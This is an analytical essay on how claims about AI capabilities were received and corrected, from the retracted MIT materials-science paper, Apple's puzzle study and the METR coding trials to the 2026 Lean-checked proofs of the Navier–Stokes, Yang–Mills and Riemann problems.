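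Two eminent MIT economists championed the paper, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize (The Wall Street Journal, *MIT Says It No Longer Stands Behind Student’s AI Research Paper*). Dellinger (2025) writes in *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* that the research had "floored" professors in the field. Before any journal had published the paper, Nature and The Atlantic covered it (Futurism, *More than just embarrassing*), and the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it (Stanford, *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*).

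Wishful thinking doesn't explain Acemoglu's enthusiasm very well, because he had argued that AI would add little to economic growth over the next decade. A reader could reasonably have found his praise more impressive because of this. But an economist who reads a draft can judge only whether the conclusions would follow if the data were as described. He usually can't tell whether they are, so the praise was almost no evidence that the data were as described. Everyone who cited the paper afterwards relied on the same unseen data, as people late in an information cascade rely on the first few answers.

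The Wall Street Journal reported that in January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of had made such gains. They could not resolve his concerns and took them to MIT, which conducted a confidential review in early February.

On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It had told Toner-Rodgers, who was no longer at MIT, to request the paper's withdrawal. He had not done so, so MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor said nobody should rely on the findings. MIT said privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong.

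The paper kept circulating while MIT dealt with it in private. On March 27, about seven weeks after the review, Innovation Growth Lab's *Experimentation Webinar Series* featured it in a session. The organisers could not have known about the confidential review, and they removed the recording after the announcement in May.

MIT's announcement removes one study from the evidence that AI tools help materials scientists, but it is not evidence that the tools fail to help. Someone who raised their estimate of the chance of large gains from 40% to 70% after reading the paper should go back to about 40%.

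### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a claim about limits, which sceptics of AI welcomed. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles because a researcher can make a puzzle gradually harder and check every move with a simulator:

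- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
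- **Checker Jumping:** swap red and blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote fewer reasoning steps as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the full method to carry out made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

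*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) describes a sharp split in the reception of *The Illusion of Thinking*. Critics of AI took the original paper as proof that the models were only "stochastic parrots", while defenders attacked its experiments. Gary Marcus's article for *The Guardian* had a headline about AIs breaking down "over puzzles a child can do". A child can solve a small Tower of Hanoi, but few children or adults could write out the 255 moves needed for eight disks without a mistake.

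In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers had tested those sizes and counted every attempt as a failure. They dropped those sizes in a revised version of their paper, but replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. Including the impossible puzzles was an embarrassing mistake, but the reported collapse did not depend on them.

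Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. He estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten, so a limit of 64,000 leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. Apple's researchers removed the towers with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well below the limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That doesn't fit the typical failure with eight disks, where the first wrong move came after only about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves required.

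A small, steady error rate explains more. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. That drop looks like a sudden collapse in reasoning, even though the model is no worse at any single move. This can't be the full explanation either. A steady error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point regardless of the number of disks, but one model sometimes went wrong within 50 moves on 12 disks and got past 100 moves on ten.

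Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he admits he ran too few trials to be sure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the models' training data. Lawsen's test suggests that the models knew the method, which is different from being able to carry it out.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to rule out answer length as the problem, and the model still failed consistently at about eight disks. It did very well on solvable River Crossing puzzles. It solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Some of this success may be because Gemini is a better model than the ones Apple tested, and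 a larger boat makes the puzzle much easier.

Only a narrow finding held up, that several leading models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure without outside tools, even when they had room to write it out. Four puzzles were too little evidence for the broader claim that such models can't reason. That claim was also a poor guide to later progress, since AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad the following month.

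Enthusiasts were no more careful with the rebuttal. Many people shared it as a serious refutation, though Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and later explained that he had meant the paper as a joke. Its first version assumed that the models had to write out every intermediate position, which made the puzzles look far too long to answer. Commenters pointed out that the models did not, and Lawsen corrected the mistake.

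### The report that 95% of AI pilots failed

In the summer of 2025, a report called *The GenAI Divide* claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. It came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to work together. *Fortune* ran a headline in August that 95% of company pilots were failing, and financial journalists partly blamed the report for a fall in technology shares that week.

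The evidence was thin for such a precise number. NANDA's researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They warned that their figures came from individual interviews rather than official company accounts, and were only "directionally accurate". If the 5% success rate refers to the 52 organisations, about three of them succeeded.

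"Return" also had a narrow meaning. The 95% figure was for AI tools built or adapted for a particular task. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for a measurable effect about six months after a pilot. A company that saved some time but had not measured it, or that needed a year to reorganise its work, would count as having no return.

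The 95% figure also includes companies that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one to successful use. The failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 75%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had reached a pilot and 40% had put one to successful use. The report also found that people in over 90% of the companies used their own chatbot accounts for work, which suggests that AI was of some use to them.

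A failure rate of 75% would still disappoint anyone who had expected quick profits. But companies also abandon many software projects that don't involve AI, and without knowing how often, it is hard to know how much of the failure to blame on AI. NANDA had an interest too, since the report recommended systems that remember and learn from their users, which is close to the technology the project promotes. Anyone suspicious of AI companies' figures should have asked the same questions about this one. Many readers instead seem to have trusted the report because it carried MIT's name, even though the university had disowned Toner-Rodgers's paper three months earlier.

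### METR's trial of programmers

Unlike the 95% report, METR's trial of AI coding tools was careful work, but its readers overstated what it showed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe how METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They described the tasks before the flip, so the tools could not change what counted as a task.

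Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut this to 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had cut it to 80. In fact, tasks on which they were allowed to use AI took 19% longer, or 119 minutes. Experts had predicted even shorter times than the programmers did, about 61 minutes for the economists and 62 for the machine-learning specialists.

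The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew them well. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models helping in this one. Earlier experiments had found gains of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a simple web server.

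Even for these programmers, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It is much more certain that they misjudged AI's effect, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they were badly wrong to think that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

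METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

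Readers misreported the second trial in both directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warned about posts that presented the 18% as a proven productivity gain, while at least one blogger wrote that METR had confirmed the original slowdown.

### Personal experience as evidence

Personal experience is good evidence of what a tool can do. A programmer who watches an AI model fix a bug knows that it can fix that bug. But she doesn't know how much time it saved, because she never finds out how long she would have taken alone. The tool may also make the work feel easier without making it quicker. If programmers would be just as likely to feel faster whether or not they were, the feeling is no evidence that the tool saved time.

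In a February 2026 essay, Matt Shumer described his own work with AI. His account was fairly good evidence that AI models could do certain programming tasks, but weak evidence of how much more he was getting done. The same caution applies to METR's belief that programmers had become faster by early 2026, which rests partly on conversations with them. METR notes that such estimates can be quite unreliable. Refusing paid work rather than giving up AI costs a programmer money, so it is stronger evidence than a good opinion in a survey, but it could also come from enjoying the tools. When METR invited one of the original programmers to join the new study, the programmer was torn between wanting to help and not wanting to give up AI, and said, "I really like using AI!"

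### How far the corrections travelled

| Claim | Who endorsed or spread it | Time to a public correction | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI led to 44% more new materials | Acemoglu, Autor, major newspapers | About six months | MIT disowned the paper |
| Reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles | Critics of language models, newspaper columnists | Days | A narrower version survived |
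| 95% of organisations got no return from AI | Business press | Weeks, from outside critics | No formal correction |
| AI made programmers 19% slower | Press, critics of coding tools | Limits stated at the outset, new data after seven months | It stands for the programmers and tools tested |

How quickly a claim was corrected depended largely on who could check it. Anyone could look up whether a River Crossing puzzle had a solution, and Thomas Bloom could quickly point to the published solutions behind OpenAI's Erdős claim. But Toner-Rodgers had not named the company in his study, so outsiders could not inspect its data.

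Critics' motives probably also mattered. People who disliked Apple's conclusion found the impossible puzzles within days, and people who disliked Lawsen's reply found his mistake. Unequal scrutiny can therefore help the public even while it misleads individuals, as long as each side has capable critics who publish what they find. Toner-Rodgers's paper may have had fewer motivated critics because both sides could find support in it. It reported that AI brought large gains but that the scientists enjoyed their work less.

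Nobody seems to have measured how many people heard each claim and how many heard its correction. MIT's announcement spread well, since several outlets that had covered the paper could report a clear reversal by a famous university. Good on Paper's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode from January, now carries a note about the announcement. METR, by contrast, had only a new estimate to announce, which it didn't trust. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls the original result being "all over the place", but its writer came across the February update only some time after METR published it.

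## How the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 were received

Within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced proofs about two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced one about a third. All three claims depended on a language model and on Lean. Outsiders could check two of them almost immediately but had to wait to check the other, and the claimants had different track records, so comparing the three helps to show what makes experts believe a claim. Nobody polled mathematicians at the time, so the evidence is what experts and journalists said in public.

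### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The prize problem is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will always continue to do so or can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

On September 8, OpenAI announced an answer in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). An unreleased model had found a whirling flow that stretches "like spaghetti" and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The official problem has four versions, two in which flows stay smooth and two in which they can break down. Proving any one settles the question, and OpenAI said it had proved both versions about breakdown.

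About 10,000 agents, copies of the model that worked in parallel and sent each other messages, found the solution in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. People collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this role to a bumblebee's.

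Reports conflict about what outsiders could see that day. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, timestamped 8:03 p.m., wrote that OpenAI had described the result on a press call without publishing it. But an X thread by OpenAI (2026), timestamped 5:20 p.m. UTC, already linked to the paper, and the company's announcement that day came with the Lean code. The press call therefore probably came first, and the paper and code followed within hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* later acknowledged that the earlier report no longer held. Someone who read only the first article would still have thought the proof was unpublished.

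Experts took the result seriously at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the first day that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though the article allowed for further scrutiny. When asked that day whether mathematicians still had a role, Timothy Gowers said "I certainly don't want to say it's not all over", according to Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*.

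The paper is 166 pages long, so hardly anyone can have followed the argument by then. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, in Science News, quotes Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". On the first day, confidence rested mostly on OpenAI's own report that the code had passed. That report was still good evidence, because anyone could have run the public code and exposed a false claim.

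### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years trying to make fluid equations break down by carefully choosing the outside force. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement. He worked with Alpöge, and both used language models. On August 15 they used the method to show that the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, can break down. They made the result public on September 7, the night before OpenAI's announcement, along with two related results and Lean code.

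Buckmaster alleged in a statement that OpenAI had heard of their progress in the previous week and then adopted the same method. He wrote that learning OpenAI's proof used a force "was a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was working that way (quoted in Live Science). According to Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume*, he also alleged that OpenAI representatives had suggested various ways to publish the result and had twice asked for Alpöge's name to be left off. He had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not accuse the company of using the drafts he and Alpöge had entered into its Codex tool.

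OpenAI denied copying. Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In its announcement, the company added that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was released. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and said it had offered them a joint announcement.

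The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. OpenAI says it began its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Both sides accept that news of the pair's work prompted the effort, but they disagree about whether OpenAI learned anything beyond the rumour.

The similar method is some evidence that OpenAI had seen Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, but probably not much. The pair had already published their approach, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and the two versions about breakdown allow a force. Suppose the agents would certainly have used a force if OpenAI had seen the pair's work, and would have done so half the time otherwise. The similarity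 would then have a likelihood ratio of 2. OpenAI's own Euler proof is slight evidence against this, since it uses no force and, according to Bubeck, a totally different method. Outsiders have no good way to find out, because they can't inspect the training data or the prompts.

The dispute is no reason to doubt the proof, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of whether it was stolen. But the dispute matters to anyone considering the company's tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the central issue as whether researchers can safely use an AI company's products for unpublished work.

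### The statement by 25 Fields medallists

On September 11, Tao (2026) announced a joint declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They wrote that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned", because the companies treat famous problems as tests of their models. For mathematicians, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

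The medallists objected in particular to haste. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was followed by years of lectures, simplification and comparison with earlier work, and the ideas eventually reached textbooks. The medallists complained that companies often announce solutions without taking time to present them properly, make the new ideas clear or cite the people whose work they used. They thought this also raised questions of authorship and plagiarism.

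The mathematicians who signed the declaration warned about AI while accepting its abilities. The full text, in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, opens by saying that language models have improved so dramatically that they can solve major open problems in many fields. The signatories also accepted that AI could speed up research. Leading mathematicians have an obvious interest in playing down AI that does their work, so these concessions are better evidence of the models' abilities than similar praise from OpenAI. But someone who saw only a headline about a "threat" could easily have taken the declaration as a sign that experts doubted the proof.

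### The 722 manuscripts and the Navier–Stokes code

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on October 6 was harder to react to than a single proof, because nobody could believe or disbelieve all of them at once. The company soon withdrew or revised 17 of them (2.4%), but specialists had not yet read most of the rest. One specialist spending a week on each manuscript would need about fourteen years to read all 722.

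Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on October 29 complained more about volume and secrecy than about errors. According to Hindustan Times, they said that AI companies had flooded the field with nearly unreadable papers while keeping the details of other results private, which risked "creating an illusion of progress". Some of the 722 manuscripts the model wrote may be important, but their number doesn't measure how much mathematicians learned from them.

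On the day of the release, Bastounis and colleagues at Cambridge published their finding that the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code don't match. To illustrate the general problem, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 this gives −1 and the true value is 1. Astra found the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote code that Lean accepted. The theorem was true and the code correct, but the written proof was still wrong.

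The Navier–Stokes mismatches are subtler. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function, which measure how fast it changes, using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is slightly weaker. Elsewhere, the code bounds the effect of the fluid's pressure using a formula with a quantity missing from the paper's version, and it proves the bound by a different argument.

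Bastounis and colleagues stressed that they were not calling the paper wrong. Their finding should make readers trust the paper's individual steps less, about as much as if no code existed. But a headline saying that the Lean check "does not match" the proof can lead people to doubt the theorem as well.

### Yang–Mills and the proof kept private

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. To solve the prize problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists, meaning it is mathematically consistent without approximations, and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap").

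On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof of only the existence part. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, quotes the announcement in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). According to OpenAI, a model had produced the written proof by September 9, and the company finished the Lean version on October 16. But OpenAI gave the proof only to its committee of five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross.

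Woit reports that a group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results called on it to publish the details immediately. The committee said in its November 3 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that it was checking whether the definitions in the code matched the standard ones. On November 10 it said it was satisfied and released the code, which is about a million lines long. It still withheld the written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that part of the material was missing.

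Secrecy counted against this claim less than it usually would. A company that suspected its proof was faulty would be unlikely to give it to five experts, one of whom, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the official description of the problem. But OpenAI had chosen the committee, and for two weeks nobody outside the committee could look for mistakes.

The hard part was confirming that the theorem in the code was about Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues admitted on November 25 that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish this. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, which builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who wrote the problem's official description with Jaffe, thinks "ten Balabans" would have finished the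 proof by the 1990s.

Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof still doesn't count as half of the prize problem. Jaffe and Witten's description excludes proofs of "weak existence", which show that a series of approximations has some limit, unless they also establish important properties of that limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof is exactly this kind. "Publicity stunt" is a discrediting label, but his argument is specific enough for specialists to test against the description and the code.

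Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but this does not answer Woit's objection, because a proof can be a milestone without satisfying the terms of the prize. The committee's approval is stronger evidence that the proof satisfies them, because Jaffe knows what the description was meant to exclude. However, the committee did not discuss Woit's objection in its statement of November 25, so a non-specialist has good reason to believe the theorem but less reason to believe that it settles the existence half of the problem.

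OpenAI had claimed even more in October, including a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. On November 25 the committee released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed. It said it would not delay publication again until physicists had openly discussed how to handle such results. After reading the new documents, Woit objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the supposed completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. If he is right, the claim was overstated, and the month of secrecy had protected it from challenge.

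### The Riemann proof

The zeta function is a formula that encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann Hypothesis is the conjecture that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some that are well understood, lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given number can stray from its expected value.

Alpöge published his 17 million lines of Lean code on November 20 in 175,187 files, with only a four-page note. He said he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code also covers the generalised hypothesis, a broader statement about a family of similar functions.

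The first reports were cautious. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) called these Alpöge's claims and "not independently accepted results". IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* cited Scientific American's view that experts would soon find out whether the code stated the problem correctly and whether the proof was right. Both articles were accurate on November 20 but out of date a day later, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between reports.

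Reports also differ on who confirmed the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued one joint statement, which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. Mint credits "two separate maths groups" in its headline and names those two organisations in the article. The communities applied four criteria from a blog post of November 12, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have chosen the criteria to suit his proof.

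Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and obtained the same exported proof, which several checking programs accepted. Two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The programs read only the exported proof, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered with them.

Members of the community checked the statement separately. They copied Mathlib's already vetted definition of the Riemann Hypothesis into a separate file and used two different tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

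Two mathematicians published their own checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled every file and ran two kernels. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to his results, his scripts and an explanation of why the formal theorems match the intended statements. He ran the check with Anthropic's Claude Code, but anyone who distrusts it can repeat the steps without it.

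HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes how Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several more checkers. Five files hit one checker's step limit, but passed once he raised it. He also checked whether other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis could be proved from Alpöge's theorem. This test is useful because a subtly wrong definition would probably have made one of those proofs fail.

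All these checks used the same Lean library, Mathlib, so they were not fully independent. A mistake in Mathlib's definition could have misled everyone, though many experts had looked for one. By the end of November there was little reason to doubt the theorem.

People still did not understand the proof. Rubinstein began writing a readable account with the help of three AI systems, and the draft grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. It covers only the original hypothesis and depends on thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove outright. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on November 25. The Clay Mathematics Institute's decision about the prize is separate.

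### What moved belief

| | Navier–Stokes | Yang–Mills existence | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | OpenAI | OpenAI | Alpöge, with Claude |
| Released at once | Paper and Lean code, on the day of the announcement | An announcement, with the proof going only to a committee | Lean code and a four-page note |
| First outside confirmation | Anyone could run the code from the first day, and Hansen of the Cambridge group accepted in October that it solves the problem | The committee, after 15 days | The Lean and Mathlib communities, after one day |
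| Main complaint | Credit and conduct | Secrecy, and whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced | Nobody fully understands it |

Belief in the proofs seems to have depended more on how easily they could be checked than on trust in the claimant. If trust had decided the matter, experts should have treated OpenAI's two claims alike, but they largely accepted the Navier–Stokes proof on the first day, while Buckmaster's allegations were spreading, and many withheld judgement on Yang–Mills until the code came out.

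On the same day as the Yang–Mills claim, OpenAI announced two other major results and released the model's output for both. One proved the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around, and the other disproved a long-standing assumption about the speed of algorithms. Hindustan Times raised the question of how seriously to take a result only for Yang–Mills. If the credit dispute had caused a general loss of trust in OpenAI by October, that would have affected how all three were received.

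Alpöge's record supports the same conclusion. He had earned some trust before he announced the Riemann proof, since Fortune (2026) reported in July that he and Claude had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Journalists still called the Riemann proof unverified on November 20. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it the next day, though his reputation had not changed. He and Ethan Sussman also say they have an existence proof for Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions and have posted their work openly. The check of that proof had not been completed, and Alpöge's name did not persuade Woit, who described it as tens of thousands of pages of "unchecked slop".

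Checking a proof requires a vetted definition of the problem as well as public code. Mathlib already had a vetted definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, so people could compare Alpöge's theorem with it in a day. Yang–Mills had no such definition, so the committee had to write its own tests, and Woit continued to dispute the result after the code was public.

How much attention a claim received probably still depended on trust. Maier gave two reasons to treat this proof differently from the false ones that appear every year, and one was Alpöge's standing as a serious number theorist. If a stranger had released the 17 million lines, dozens of people might not have compiled them within a day. The autumn's claims can't be used to check this, because no unknown person released a comparable proof.

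These comparisons also involve only a few experts and reporters, so they show little about the general public. The public mostly heard that somebody had checked a proof and had to decide whether to trust that report.

### Truth, credit, conduct and understanding

People who reacted to the proofs were often answering different questions, such as whether the theorem is true, who deserves the credit, whether the claimant behaved fairly, and whether anyone understands the proof. Lean can largely settle the first once people agree on the formal statement. Each question needs its own evidence, and an answer to one is usually a poor guide to the rest. The Riemann theorem is almost certainly true although nobody fully understands the proof, and the allegations against OpenAI, even if correct, would not make the Navier–Stokes theorem any less true.

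The questions overlap in places. Unfair conduct is a reason to doubt claims that nobody has checked, such as those in the remaining Yang–Mills material. Who deserves credit affects what a proof shows about AI's abilities, because a model that completed other people's programme did less by itself than one that invented the approach.

Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes a September 15 panel at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prizewinning mathematicians and computer scientists meet young researchers. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who works at OpenAI, complained on the panel that the "top line" was being buried. The top line was that an AI system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI benefits when people talk about that instead of its conduct, so Tsimerman had an interest in making the complaint.

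He was partly right. Axios wrote that the credit dispute had "overshadowed" the solution, and a reader who followed only the dispute could have missed how remarkable the result was. But "buried" is too strong, since Axios, Quanta Magazine and Scientific American all put the result in their headlines.

Michael Harris and Geordie Williamson, also on the panel, raised questions about OpenAI's conduct. There is a good case for giving such questions as much attention as the theorem. Mathematicians share unfinished ideas because they expect others to credit them, and they may stop if a company with 10,000 agents can finish the work within a week of hearing a rumour. The discussion in Heidelberg could still affect the rules for future announcements, though not whether the Navier–Stokes theorem was true.

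The medallists' case for understanding is even stronger because many experts already assumed these theorems were true. A mathematician told *The New York Times* that AI can now answer questions without getting any value from them, like "machines that can lift weights for you at the gym". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said a Riemann proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics if it was both correct and understood. Physicists had relied on Yang–Mills theory for decades without an existence proof, and Witten doubts that a proof will change how they work.

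## What people conclude once a claim is accepted

A person can be certain that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct and still expect little from AI outside mathematics. To change their view of AI, they would also have to infer from this one success how well AI will do on other tasks. Under Bayes' rule, how much their view should change depends on how much more probable such a proof would be if AI were close to doing most intellectual work than if it were not. Someone who thinks the proof equally probable in both cases can accept it without changing their view of AI.

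People who accepted the results of autumn 2026 drew different conclusions from them. A week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for anyone to predict, "has already started". A week after the Riemann proof, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that the Singularity had not quite arrived, because people still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and interpret the output.

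### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, people no longer see it as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put this tendency, known as the AI effect, into words around 1970. People usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet, but Tesler wrote in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". While the popular version describes a research field that loses credit for the problems it solves, Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

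Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025) quotes her in *The AI effect today* and adds that the denial always comes after the machine's success. The timing matters because critics who had never thought checkers required thinking were not changing their minds.

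Some people clearly did change their minds about chess. A computer science teacher at the University of Virginia recalls that people once thought world-class chess required some of the highest human intelligence and creativity. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with the game. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to The Daily Omnivore's *AI Effect* (2013), people complained that Deep Blue had used only "brute force methods" and wasn't really intelligent.

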